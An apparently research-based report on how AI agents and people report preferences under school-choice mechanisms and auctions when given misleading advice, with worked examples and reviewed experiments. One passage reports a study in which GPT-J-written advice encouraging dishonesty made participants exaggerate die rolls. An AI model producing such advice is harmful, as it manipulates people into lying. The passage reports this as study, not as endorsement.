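# Truthful reporting by AI agents when other agents give them misleading advice

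## What a truthful report is, and when advice should not change it

Suppose a family asks an AI agent to apply for a school place on its behalf. The agent knows that the family likes school B best and school D second, and it has to send a ranking of schools to the city's assignment office. Before it does, another family's agent tells it that B is popular and D is the safe choice, and advises it to put D first. Should the agent follow this advice?

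This is a question about truthful reporting, a subject economists developed for auctions, school admissions and similar procedures, where somebody must decide who gets what and only the participants have the information needed to decide well. The economists had human participants in mind, but people have begun to let AI agents bid, apply and negotiate for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) treats such agents as delegates who act on behalf of a principal. Whether a delegate should heed the message about school D depends much more on the rule the office uses to turn rankings into places than on how persuasive the message is.

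### The terms

An agent's *private information*, which economists also call its *type*, is what the agent knows and others cannot observe, such as the preferences it represents, what an item is worth to it, or a signal it has seen. Its *report* is what it tells a mechanism or another agent about that information. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome. *Advice* is a non-binding suggestion from another party about what to report or believe, and it is *misleading* if following it would make the report false or leave the follower worse off. Most advice is *cheap talk*, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and nobody can verify it.

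A *truthful report* is one that matches the agent's private information, whatever the reason for giving it. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, prefer "straightforward" because they find "truthtelling" a "morally laden term", and a parent who ranks schools out of their true order of preference is hardly lying. This report uses "truthful" because it is more common, but implies no moral judgment by it.

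A truthful report can be wrong about the world. If the family prefers D but the agent's information indicates B, an agent that ranks B first is reporting truthfully from wrong information. An agent can also report truthfully while misunderstanding the mechanism. Participants in laboratory studies usually receive their preferences as a list of money values, and Guillén and Hing (2013), in *Lying through Their Teeth*, suspect that many who rank truthfully are "just restating their induced preferences". A language-model agent (a large language model that decides what to report from a written description of the situation) often gets its values in the same form and can copy them too. So a truthful ranking from an agent that nobody has advised is weak evidence that the agent knows why reporting truthfully is safe. Misleading advice is a better test, because only an agent that understands the mechanism,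 rather than just copying its values, has a reason to ignore the advice.

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no false report gives an agent a better outcome than the true one, whatever the other agents report. In symbols, let *t* be the agent's true type, *r* any other report it could make, *o* the other agents' reports, and *f*(*r*, *o*) the outcome the agent gets from those reports. The mechanism is strategy-proof for this agent if, for every *t*, *r* and *o*, an agent of type *t* likes *f*(*t*, *o*) at least as well as *f*(*r*, *o*).

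Because the condition holds for every *o*, the agent does not need to forecast what the others will do, and advice that only offers such a forecast is useless to it. The condition also allows ties, so a false report may do exactly as well as the true one on a given day. An agent that follows bad advice will therefore often see no sign that anything went wrong.

Strategy-proof mechanisms are hard to find. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a caution against expecting too much of mechanism design. The theorem states, roughly, that when there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may have any preferences over them, a reasonable mechanism can be strategy-proof only if one participant dictates the result. Exceptions are possible when preferences are restricted. In school assignment, each student cares only about her own seat,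 and in a single-item auction, each bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays. The mechanisms below fall within these exceptions.

### Choosing from a set that others have fixed

The simplest strategy-proof mechanism is *serial dictatorship*. The office puts the students in some priority order, and each in turn gets her highest-ranked school that still has a seat. When the agent's turn comes, earlier students have already determined which schools remain. The agent's ranking only determines which of those schools its student gets, so misstating the family's wishes can get her a worse school but never a better one.

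Given the other agents' reports *o*, an agent's obtainable set *M*(*o*) contains everything it could get by sending some report (Gonczarowski and colleagues call this set the menu). By a theorem that they credit to Peter Hammond (1979), a matching mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if each agent always receives its favourite member of its obtainable set. If the mechanism is strategy-proof, a truthful report does at least as well as any other, and each member of the set results from some report, so a truthful report must get the agent its favourite member. Conversely, if a truthful report always gets the agent its favourite member, no false report can do better, because whatever a false report gets is also in the set.

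An agent that receives advice about its report can ask whether the report changes the options available to it or only determines which of them it gets. In the second case, the advice gives it no reason to misreport. This is much easier to see in some mechanisms than in others. Obvious strategy-proofness is a stricter standard that concerns how easily an agent can see it.

### Top trading cycles

In this example, four students, H, 1, 2 and 3, apply to four schools, A, B, C and D, which have one seat each. The agent acts for H, who values B at 20, D at 15, A at 10 and C at 5, as in Guillén and Hing's experiment. H has top priority at D. Student 1 has top priority at B, student 2 comes next, and H ranks below both. Student 2 has top priority at A, and student 3 has top priority at C.

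Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, in *The Boston Public School Match*, describe top trading cycles as a virtual exchange of priorities. It runs in rounds:

1. Each student points to her favourite school among those with seats left, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there.
2. Following the pointers must lead to at least one closed loop, since there are finitely many students and schools.
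3. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves. A school whose seats have run out leaves too.
4. The remaining students and schools point again, until every student has a seat or has run out of listed schools.

Suppose student 1 wants D most. If the agent ranks truthfully, H points to B, B points to student 1, student 1 points to D, and D points to H. This forms a loop, so H gets B, worth 20, and student 1 gets D. In effect, they have traded priorities. If the agent instead follows the advice and ranks D first, H and D point to each other. H then gets D, worth 15, without a trade, so following the advice leaves H 5 worse off.

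Now suppose student 1 wants B most. Student 1 and B point to each other, and both leave in the first round. H, reporting truthfully, points to D in the next round, and D is still pointing to H, so H gets D. H would also have gotten D by following the advice to put D first.

H cannot lose D by trying for B, although that is the worry behind the advice. D points at H for as long as H remains, so any loop through D must include H. Gonczarowski and colleagues generalize this argument. The order in which the office clears loops is well known not to affect the result, so the office can clear every loop that does not contain H before it looks at her ranking. The schools that remain are H's obtainable set, which therefore does not depend on her ranking. Every trail of pointers now ends at H, so whichever school she points to closes a loop and becomes hers. In the example, the set is B and D if student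 1 wants D (with students 2 and 3 taking A and C), and D alone if student 1 wants B.

### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, uses the same inputs and a different procedure:

1. Each student proposes to her first choice. Each school tentatively holds its highest-priority proposers, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student proposes to her next choice. Each school considers the newcomers together with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others.
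3. When no school rejects anybody, the tentative places become final.

H is protected because schools accept students only tentatively. If she proposes to B and is rejected, she proposes to D, which compares her with the student it holds just as if she had come first. Since H has top priority at D, it lets the other student go. The rejection delays her by a round but doesn't lose her the seat. If student 1 wants D and students 2 and 3 want A and C, H gets B by reporting truthfully and D by submitting the advised ranking. If student 1 wants B instead, H gets D under either ranking.

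This is not yet a proof, because it doesn't rule out that H's proposal to B sets off a chain of displacements that comes back to hurt her. Ruling that out from the usual description of the procedure takes some technical work. Gonczarowski and colleagues give a second description that makes the result clear. It leaves H out and runs the procedure in reverse, with the schools making offers down their priority lists and each student holding the best offer so far. H's obtainable set is every school that ranks her above the student it ends up with, and she gets the school in that set that she ranked highest. In the first case above, the reverse run puts student 1 at D, 2 at A and 3 at C, and leaves B empty. H outranks student 1 at D and nobody occupies B, so her set is B and D, as before. The schools have to make the offers in this run because, if students proposed, a school could look open to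 H and then reject her after her arrival had displaced a few others in turn.

The two mechanisms do not always give H the same set. Suppose student 1 ranks D first and B second, and student 2 ranks B first. Under top trading cycles, H and student 1 still trade, and H gets B. Under deferred acceptance, student 2 has higher priority at B, so H moves on to D and displaces student 1, who then moves to B and displaces student 2. H and student 1 would each prefer the other's seat, but the procedure blocks the swap because it would give H a seat at B ahead of student 2. Economists call the outcome of deferred acceptance *stable*, since no student loses a seat she prefers to somebody with lower priority. Top trading cycles lets students make every trade that helps them, but its outcome may not be stable. A school board can reasonably care which mechanism it gets, but an agent deciding what to report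 has no reason to, since both give H the best school in her set if she ranks truthfully.

### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 30 to the agent and the highest rival bid is 25. If the agent bids 30, it wins, pays 25 and gains 5. Another agent advises it to bid 20 to leave itself a margin, but if it does, it loses the auction and gains nothing.

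The others' bids set the price at 25, so the agent's obtainable set has two outcomes, getting the item for 25 or getting nothing and paying nothing, and its bid only selects between them. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) restates the argument of William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price she pays. The advice to leave a margin would make sense if winners paid their own bids, but in this auction the rivals' bids determine the winner's margin.

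If the highest rival bid had been 18, bids of 20 and 30 would both have won at 18, for a gain of 12. If it had been 35, both would have lost. The advice to bid 20 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 20 and 30, when the agent misses a gain. Advice to bid 40 does harm if the highest rival bid is between 30 and 40. With a rival bid of 35, for example, the agent wins but pays 5 more than its value. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, makes the same comparison in a small auction with bids in whole dollars from 0 to 7, where a tie means no sale. For a bidder with a value of $3.50, the best bid is $4. Bidding $7 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and in each case the bidder wins at a price above the value. Bidding $3 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, when a bid of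 $4 would have won and gained 50 cents.

### Where the advice would be right

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by a different rule, now known as the *Boston mechanism*. Each school first fills its seats with students who listed it first, in priority order. Any remaining seats go to students who listed it second, then third, and so on. Each assignment is final as soon as it is made, so a student rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already full of students who listed it first, including some with lower priority than hers.

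Suppose that, of the same four students, student 1 wants B, student 2 wants A and student 3 wants D. If H ranks truthfully, she tries for B and loses it to student 1. In the same step, D goes to student 3, because H's top priority there doesn't count unless she ranks D first. A is also taken, so H ends up at C, worth 5. If she had ranked D first, she would have got D, worth 15, so putting D first is now good advice.

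The table shows H's result under the true ranking and under the advised ranking (D, B, A, C) for four combinations of the others' first choices.

| First choices of students 1, 2, 3 | Top trading cycles: true / advised | Deferred acceptance: true / advised | Boston mechanism: true / advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, C | 20 / 15 | 20 / 15 | 20 / 15 |
| D, B, C | 20 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 10 / 15 |
| B, A, D | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 5 / 15 |
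| B, A, C | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |

The advised ranking never does better than the truthful one in the columns for the strategy-proof mechanisms. In the Boston column, it does better in two rows, worse in one and the same in one. If H thought the four rows equally likely, the advised ranking would bring her 15 on average, compared with 12.5 for the truthful one. But to tell which ranking is better under Boston, she needs some view of what the others will do, which she doesn't need under a strategy-proof mechanism.

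Boston's parents got this sort of advice from official and unofficial sources. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes the city's 2004 school guide, which told families who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the city's West Zone recommended either ranking a well-liked school with spare places first, or ranking a popular school first and a "safe" one second. Some families seem to have acted on such reasoning. At the Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, 151 students ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second, which was useless because students who ranked it first had already filled the school. The records don't show true preferences, so some of that gap could be taste, though the Lyndon stands out sharply from other schools in its zone. Other families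 plainly didn't understand that a second choice could be wasted. The Timilty, a citywide middle school, had 263 seats and 618 students who ranked it first, yet 536 more ranked it second.

An honest agent is at a disadvantage under such a rule. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled the Boston mechanism with some families who report sincerely and others who report strategically, and found that the sincere students in effect lose priority to the strategic ones. This unfairness was a central argument for change, and in July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. Under the new rule, the parents' group's previously useful advice to put a less popular school first would have been misleading.

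An agent therefore has to know which rule it faces, and the rule's name may not be enough. Of the five matching mechanisms that Hoshino and colleagues compare, deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and random serial dictatorship are strategy-proof for students. The Boston mechanism is not, and neither is a variant of deferred acceptance that gives up some stability to place students better. The guarantee for deferred acceptance also covers only students, and it assumes that they may list as many schools as they wish. Boston allowed five under its old rule. If deferred acceptance in the third row of the table allowed only one school, H would get nothing by listing B but would get D by listing D. A limit on the list can thus make "play safe" good advice even under deferred acceptance.

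### Advice that carries news

Under any rule, an agent also has good reason to change its report when another agent's message changes its private information. Suppose the message is that school B will close its music department, the reason the family liked the school. If that is credible, B may now be worth 12 to the family instead of 20. D is then at the top of the family's true ranking, and a report that puts D first is as truthful as the earlier report was.

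Much advice mixes such news with other information. "B has six applicants for every seat" is a fact about the competition, not about how much the family would enjoy B. It could be decisive in the Boston mechanism, but in deferred acceptance it should not change the ranking unless the agent has some reason to read popularity as a sign of quality. That depends on how much the agent already knows. In Zhu and colleagues' school experiments with language models, each school's value combines a component common to all students, between 40 and 70, with a personal component between 0 and 20. If an agent had only partial information about those numbers, another agent's enthusiasm for a school would be real evidence about the common component. The agents in these experiments know their own values, so they have nothing left to learn from it. In the auctions, values are drawn independently for each bidder,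 so a rival's opinion is no evidence of what the item is worth to anyone else.

### Three routes from advice to report

Advice to put D first can thus end in the same altered ranking for quite different reasons.

Advice can change the agent's *belief about which report will get it the best outcome*. The agent still values B at 20 but now thinks that listing B first will make it lose D. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the agent has misunderstood the rule, and a better explanation should correct the mistake.

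Advice can change the agent's belief about its private information, so that it now thinks B is worth less than it did before. This change is reasonable if the adviser knows something about B, but not if the adviser only sounds sure. Explaining the mechanism to the agent would not undo this change. The agent's new ranking is truthful given what it now believes, but an experimenter who compares it with the original values will count it as false.

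Advice can also work by *social pressure*, without either kind of change in belief. The agent goes along because others said so, or because it takes the suggestion for an order. *Conformity* means changing one's answer towards that of others because they gave it. Participants in experiments may similarly try to do what they think the experimenter wants, so Guillén and Hing prefaced their advice with a notice that it was an example to consider and not an instruction.

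The final ranking alone does not show which route the advice took. An experimenter can ask the agent afterwards how much it values each school, which should reveal a change in beliefs about B. She can also give the same advice under the Boston mechanism and under deferred acceptance to see whether the agent responds to the rule, or vary how many others give the advice while keeping its content fixed. The last test is the hardest to interpret, because five agents who agree exert more pressure than one and may also be better evidence. The routes fit people and language models more naturally than they fit a *reward-trained agent*, which learns what to report by repeated trial and reward. Such an agent treats a suggestion as one more input, and the suggestion influences its report to the extent that following it has been rewarded.

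### Measuring departures from the truth

The usual measure for rankings is the *truth-telling rate*, which Hoshino and colleagues define as the share of students whose stated ranking exactly matches their true one. A student who swaps her two least-liked schools lowers the rate as much as one who reverses her whole list, so some studies also report the share of students who put their true favourite first.

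A *distance between rankings* measures how far a report is from the true ranking. Zhu and colleagues use the normalised Kendall distance, which is the fraction of school pairs that the report puts in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs. H's true order is B, D, A, C and the advised order is D, B, A, C, so one of the six pairs is wrong and the distance is about 0.17. A complete reversal scores 1. The measure needs complete rankings. If a procedure asks students about one school at a time and places a student after her first answer, there is no pair to compare, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a recorded distance of zero then doesn't show whether she answered truthfully.

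In auctions, the natural measure is *bid minus value*. The advised bid of 20 on an item worth 30 scores −10. Averaging these differences shows whether bidders tend to bid below or above value, but one bidder at −10 and another at +10 average to zero. Studies therefore also report the average absolute deviation, which is 10 for that pair.

All of these measure how far a report is from the truth, but not how much the agent loses by misreporting. The bid of 20 is always 10 below value, but the bidder forgoes 5 if the highest rival bid is 25 and nothing if it is 15. The advised ranking is always one swap from the truthful one, but in the table H loses 5 by submitting it in some rows and nothing in others. To attribute any departure to advice, a study also needs the same measure from comparable agents who received no advice, since people and language models misreport to some extent even without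 it.

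## What misleading advice does to people

Student H comes from a laboratory experiment in which Guillén and Hing gave some participants good advice about ranking schools, some bad advice, some both, and some none. The 109 participants, all students at the University of Sydney, each made one decision as H in a market where the other three students were computer players that maximised their own payoffs. This meant nobody could misreport out of kindness or spite towards another person, so confusion is a likelier explanation for false rankings.

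The market used top trading cycles. Participants had ten minutes to read a description with a solved example, and then tried, for money, to work out an assignment of six students to three schools by hand. They then saw H's values for the schools (the numbers already given, in dollars) and submitted a ranking. H's priority at D was weaker than in the simplified example above, because student 3 also had local priority there and a lottery decided between them, but ranking truthfully was still her best strategy.

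Participants saw the advice on the same screen as the values, presented as something they might read in a newspaper or hear from an acquaintance. The right advice was to rank schools by their true value, because the mechanism is designed to give truthful people the best chance at the schools they favour. The wrong advice was to be realistic, because top schools attract many applicants, and to put the local school first if it was quite good. For H, that meant putting D first. Participants who received both saw them in random order.

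| Advice | Participants | Put B, the true favourite, first | Put D, the local school, first | Whole ranking truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 21 (81%) | 5 (19%) | 73% |
| Right | 28 | 14 (50%) | 12 (43%) | 50% |
| Wrong | 29 | 10 (34%) | 19 (66%) | 28% |
| Both | 26 | 11 (42%) | 15 (58%) | 42% |

Guillén and Hing published two sets of figures for this experiment. In the abstract of their 2013 working paper, truthful reporting falls from over 80% to 35%, counting only the first choice. In the 2014 journal version, it falls from above 70% to below 30%, counting the whole ranking.

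People told the truth less often with wrong advice than with no advice, a difference significant at the 1% level. They also told the truth less often with both wrong and correct advice than with no advice, a difference significant at the 5% level.

Right advice also went with less truth-telling than no advice, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level. Guillén and Hing suggest that people may find correct advice hard to believe when the mechanism is complicated, or may think that copying out the given order is too simple to be worth an experiment. Either is possible, but the difference could also be chance, and later experiments with correct advice mostly point the other way. (The literature review in Hermstrüwer (2025), *Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice*, has this result backwards and credits right advice with raising truth-telling in Guillén and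 Hing's experiment.)

### Default or understanding?

Guillén and Hing conclude that participants in the group without advice mostly told the truth by default, and that many people abandoned this default once somebody gave them a reason to. Anyone who understood the mechanism should have ignored the wrong advice, so the 28% who stayed truthful despite it are roughly an upper limit on the share who understood. Some of the 28% may have missed the advice, since five participants said they hadn't read it. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the truthful rankings in the no-advice group came from people who did not know why they were right.

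The questionnaire after the task supports this reading. Knowing the computer players' preferences doesn't help under a strategy-proof mechanism, yet 23 of the 48 truthful participants in the tabulated answers said they would have changed their ranking if they had known them, including 7 of the 21 who had received no advice. Of the 20 participants who had put B first and got it, only one said they would reconsider their ranking if they could play again. All nine who had put B first and ended up at C said they would reconsider, although no other ranking could have got most of them a better school. Some of them had apparently seen a truthful ranking as a gamble on the best school.

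Most participants had also solved the hand calculation correctly, but Guillén and Hing found no correlation between solving it and ranking truthfully. It seems people could carry out the procedure without seeing what it implied for their own ranking.

Participants were not paid for these answers, and the tabulated answers about the computer players leave out 11 of the 28 people in the right-advice group. The groups were also small, so the 95% intervals for the truth-telling rate are wide: about 54% to 86% without advice and about 15% to 46% with wrong advice. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the share who understood could be anywhere from a small minority to nearly half.

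A bigger problem is that the wrong advice was more convincing than the right advice. Guillén and Hing concede that it was "noticeably more intuitive". It takes one sentence to explain why it might be wise to avoid a crowded school. It takes much longer to explain why truthful reporting is safe under top trading cycles, and the right advice didn't include that explanation. Guillén and Hing reply that fully rational participants should disregard advice in any case. That is a fair defence of their claim that participants didn't understand the mechanism, but it doesn't show how people would respond to right and wrong advice that were equally well argued.

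Participants also made only one decision, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Guillén and Hing chose this design because families usually apply for a school place only once, and they doubt that repetition would have helped much, given the lottery. Their results support this doubt. Participants who misstated their first choice earned $14.62 on average, while those who stated it truthfully earned $14.46. Misreporting could still hurt a participant and, for any given lottery draw, could never help. But a participant who compared earnings with the others afterwards would have seen no sign that the advice was bad.

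### Facts about what others do

The question about the computer players' preferences was hypothetical, but Guillen and Hakimov (2016), in *Not quite the best response*, tested something similar with actual decisions. Each participant made two decisions at the same time, one knowing what the others would do and one with only partial information about their strategies. Learning that others were departing from their best strategies made participants significantly less truthful. According to Guillen and Hakimov, most of them tried to respond to the changed situation but failed, because telling the truth was still the best response. More sophisticated participants were truthful more often in every condition.

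The amount of information people have about others' strategies seems to affect how truthful they are. In an earlier working paper by the same authors, *Monkey see, monkey do*, limited information lowered truth-telling under top trading cycles compared with full information or none. One possible explanation is that people with full information can work out what each ranking would get them, while people with partial information are tempted to guess.

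In these experiments, the information alone misled people, without anybody recommending a false ranking. An agent that only checks whether another agent's statements are true could therefore still be influenced in this way.

### Experience, and advice from the experienced

Guillén and Hing acknowledge that people in other experiments were less willing to follow bad advice. They cite Duffy and Feltovich's *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010) and say that most participants in that experiment quickly learned to ignore bad advice. The participants played the game of Chicken repeatedly against changing opponents. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 7 each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 3. In half of the rounds, each player received a private recommendation, drawn from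 a distribution that everybody knew.

The "bad" recommendations would have given each player 4.8 on average if both followed them, compared with 5.4 in the equilibrium where players randomise independently. People followed them less often than recommendations with an equilibrium payoff of 6 or more. But a player who expected the opponent to comply still did best by complying, so the advice was bad only for the pair and did not mislead the individual.

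Another set of recommendations, which Duffy and Feltovich call "very good", comes closer to misleading advice. Both players were usually told to cooperate, and following the recommendations would have brought them 6.8 each. But a player who was told to cooperate and expected the opponent to comply would get about 6.6 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. People followed these recommendations less often as well. Still, in nearly all cases, participants followed recommendations, including bad ones, more often than chance would predict.

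People who resist a recommendation in such a game may do so because they doubt that the other player will follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that people were reluctant to follow certain recommendations in a similar game, but the intended pattern of play emerged when their opponents were robots that always complied. Doubts about the other player are reasonable in Chicken, where the value of following a recommendation depends on what the opponent does, but they are irrelevant under a strategy-proof mechanism.

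More direct evidence that people learn exists for deferred acceptance. In *Experience Transmission* (Min Zhu, 2015), participants played the same matching game for 15 periods and then wrote advice for successors who would have the same preferences. They earned a percentage of what their successors earned, so they had reason to be sincere. In one of the experiment's two markets, participants had different favourites, and everyone had to state their favourite truthfully to reach the best stable outcome. In the other, they competed for the same places, and some false rankings usually led to the same result as the truth.

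In the first period, 25% of participants were truthful in the market with different favourites and 53% in the competitive one. After 15 periods, 81% of participants in the market with different favourites and 69% in the competitive market advised their successors to be truthful. Successors who read this advice were more truthful than the first group, but the effect was not statistically significant in the competitive market. Other successors saw no advice, only a record of earlier participants' strategies and the average earnings from each. This raised truth-telling in the market with different favourites and lowered it in the competitive one. When a false ranking often earns as much as a true one, a record of earnings gives participants little reason to rank truthfully.

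Passing advice from one person to the next can also reduce truth-telling. Zhu reports that in an experiment by Ding and Schotter, each participant played only once before advising the next, and truth-telling under deferred acceptance fell over time. These advisers had as much reason to be helpful as advisers with much more experience, so their inexperience plausibly explains the difference in results.

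People do discount some advisers. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2006) studied coordination games in which a non-player recommended a strategy. The advice was less effective when the adviser appeared to have a financial stake in it. The wrong advice in Guillén and Hing's study had no identified source, so participants had no such reason to distrust it.

### When the organiser says that truth is safe

School districts and other organisers can also give advice. Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested this with first-year economics students who had to write an essay on one of three topics. They first asked the students for their favourite topic, and most named the same one. They then used top trading cycles to divide the students equally among the topics. Students received a description of the mechanism, a description of its strategy-proofness,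 or both. Describing strategy-proofness significantly raised truth-telling, while describing the mechanism lowered it.

*The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* (Masuda, Mikami and colleagues, 2022) found a similar benefit in a multi-unit Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to several units. Advice about strategy-proofness raised truthful bidding from 20% to 47%, though more than half of the bids were still untruthful.

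Hermstrüwer's experiment separated the rules from the advice more fully and ran the same comparison under the Boston mechanism. Its 235 participants applied for university places worth 100, 67, 25 or 0 points, and the values were the same for everyone. Some participants read the rules with examples, some read only about the best strategy, and some read both. Under deferred acceptance, the advice stated plainly that the mechanism was strategy-proof and gave an example of a swap that would not help.

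Among participants given only the rules, 53% were truthful under deferred acceptance, where telling the truth is safe. This was not significantly different from the rate under the Boston mechanism, which often punishes truth-telling, even though participants had correctly answered control questions about the instructions. Strategic information strongly raised truth-telling under deferred acceptance, with or without the rules (p = 0.002 in both cases). The share of stable assignments rose from 33% to 100% with strategic information alone and to 88% with both strategic information and the rules. Unlike Guillen and Hakimov, Hermstrüwer did not find that adding the rules significantly reduced truth-telling.

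Under the Boston mechanism, the strategic information explained how a false ranking might help. Truth-telling fell, though significantly (at the 5% level) only among participants who also read the rules. But participants did not become significantly better at misreporting. Three of the five applicants in each market should have moved their second choice down, and no more than a quarter of the participants in those roles did so under any form of information.

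The participants who read only the strategic information had not seen the rules, so they could not have worked out that reporting truthfully was safe. They took the experimenter's word for it. That may be good enough for a school district, as families who trust the district will report truthfully whether or not they understand why. But people who are truthful because they trust one adviser may follow another who sounds just as trustworthy. Among these experiments, only Guillén and Hing's tested this, by giving one group both correct and misleading advice, and 42% of that group ranked truthfully. The correct advice carried no official endorsement, so it is still unknown how well an organiser's assurance holds up against misleading advice.

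### A chatbot that explains the rules

An AI assistant might help people understand a mechanism without telling them what to do. Kitadai and Nishino registered a laboratory trial of this idea in January 2026 (*Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?*). They planned to have 200 participants each rank four schools once in a market with three computer players. Half would have a chatbot that could answer questions about the instructions but could not recommend a ranking or reveal general properties of the mechanism, such as strategy-proofness.

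Kitadai and Nishino also planned to vary the mechanism to distinguish participants who understood it from those who followed a default. Half would face ordinary deferred acceptance, and half would face a reversed version like the one Guillen Alvarez (2020) describes in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*. The reversed version has the same theoretical properties, except that the best strategy is to submit one's preferences in reverse order. A participant who copies the order of her values will look rational under the ordinary mechanism but submit the opposite of the best ranking under the reversed one. If the chatbot improves understanding, it should help under both mechanisms.

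The trial was due to run from 30 January to 31 March 2026. Its registry entry contains no results, and Kitadai and Nishino do not appear to have published any elsewhere.

### Advice to lie

In the school experiments with strategy-proof mechanisms, honesty was in the participant's interest, and misleading advice worked by obscuring this. Advice can also influence people who know that lying earns them more. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. The payment rose from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5.

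Other participants had written advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty. Leib and colleagues used this advice to train GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to write similar texts. They screened the human and AI texts in the same way and kept 20 encouraging honesty and 20 encouraging dishonesty from each source. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice, while others knew only that either was equally likely.

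Without advice, the average report was 3.98, compared with the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so people were already exaggerating a little. When participants did not know the source, dishonest advice raised the average to 4.59 if the AI had written it and 4.58 if a person had. The share who reported a six rose from 21% without advice to 32% with AI advice and 39% with human advice. Honest advice had no significant effect, with averages of 4.00 for AI advice and 3.92 for human advice, even though there was room for improvement.

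Telling participants who had written the advice made no difference either. Reports after dishonest AI advice averaged 4.61 when people knew the source, almost the same as when they didn't, so labelling AI advice did not protect people in this experiment. Those who didn't know the source guessed it correctly 401 times out of 803, about what chance would produce. GPT-J is very weak by current standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much a newer model could influence people.

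Dishonest advice may have worked by changing how participants saw exaggerating the roll. In a survey afterwards, among participants who knew the source of the advice, those who had read dishonest advice rated exaggerating as more acceptable, more common and easier to justify than those who had read honest advice did. The dishonest-advice group rated its justifiability at 41 out of 100, compared with 28 for the honest-advice group. Participants still held themselves mostly responsible for their reports. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), their average answer was 28, and it was much the same for human and AI advisers.

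## How language-model agents report when nobody advises them

In Guillén and Hing's experiment, 73% of the people who received no advice ranked truthfully. Language models might do so much more or much less often on a similar task. Hoshino and colleagues measured how often language models submit truthful rankings, and Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared language models' bids with people's. In both studies, the models read the rules and their own preferences or values, and nobody suggested what to report.

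### Rankings in a market of five

Hoshino's markets had five agents who submitted rankings and five partners who could each accept one agent. The agents were job seekers ranking companies, students ranking high schools, or parents ranking nurseries, and only the names differed between these stories. The researchers wrote five profiles of preferences and priorities and ran 100 independent trials for each combination of mechanism, story, profile and model.

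The study used two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025 version) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 preview). GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none", the default, so it did no extended thinking before answering.

Each agent saw its own true preference list, everyone else's preferences, the partners' priorities and a description of the rules. The description left out the mechanism's name and whether the mechanism had a best strategy. The agent then submitted a ranking, which did not have to match its true list. Hoshino and colleagues gave the agents full information because it makes misreporting easiest, since an agent that knows what the others want can try to work out when a false ranking would benefit it.

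The table gives the truth-telling rates. Its coverage is uneven because the researchers plotted most of their results and gave numbers for only some of them. The human rates come from their review of earlier experiments.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Mostly near 100%; 95% on average in profiles 4 and 5 | 45–55% in the closest comparison; 30–72% elsewhere |
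| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini; higher for GPT-5.2 relative to the row below | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% on average in profiles 4 and 5 | 65–70% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Clearly the lowest of the five | Widespread misreporting |

Even if each agent usually reports truthfully, many markets can still contain at least one false ranking. If each of five agents is truthful 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are truthful in 77% of markets. At 80% per agent, that falls to 33%. When every agent ranks truthfully, top trading cycles always produces an efficient assignment, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. In some of the job-market runs, fewer than half of the trials produced an efficient assignment.

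### How close the human comparison is

The human rates for deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version come from *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024). Kesten proposed the adjusted version in 2010 to remove an inefficiency in deferred acceptance.

Suppose students X and Y both like school P best, then Q, then R, while Z likes Q best, then P, then R. Each school has one seat. P gives priority to Z, then X, then Y, and Q gives priority to X, then Y, then Z. Under deferred acceptance, P holds X and rejects Y. Y goes to Q and displaces Z, Z goes to P and displaces X, and X goes to Q and displaces Y, who ends up at R. Y's temporary place at Q didn't help Y, but it kept X and Z from getting their first choices. The adjusted procedure finds such cases, removes Q from Y's list and runs deferred acceptance again. X now gets P, Z gets Q, and Y still gets R.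 This outcome isn't stable, because Y prefers Q to R and has higher priority at Q than Z does. The procedure also isn't strategy-proof, although with some sets of preferences nobody can gain from a false ranking.

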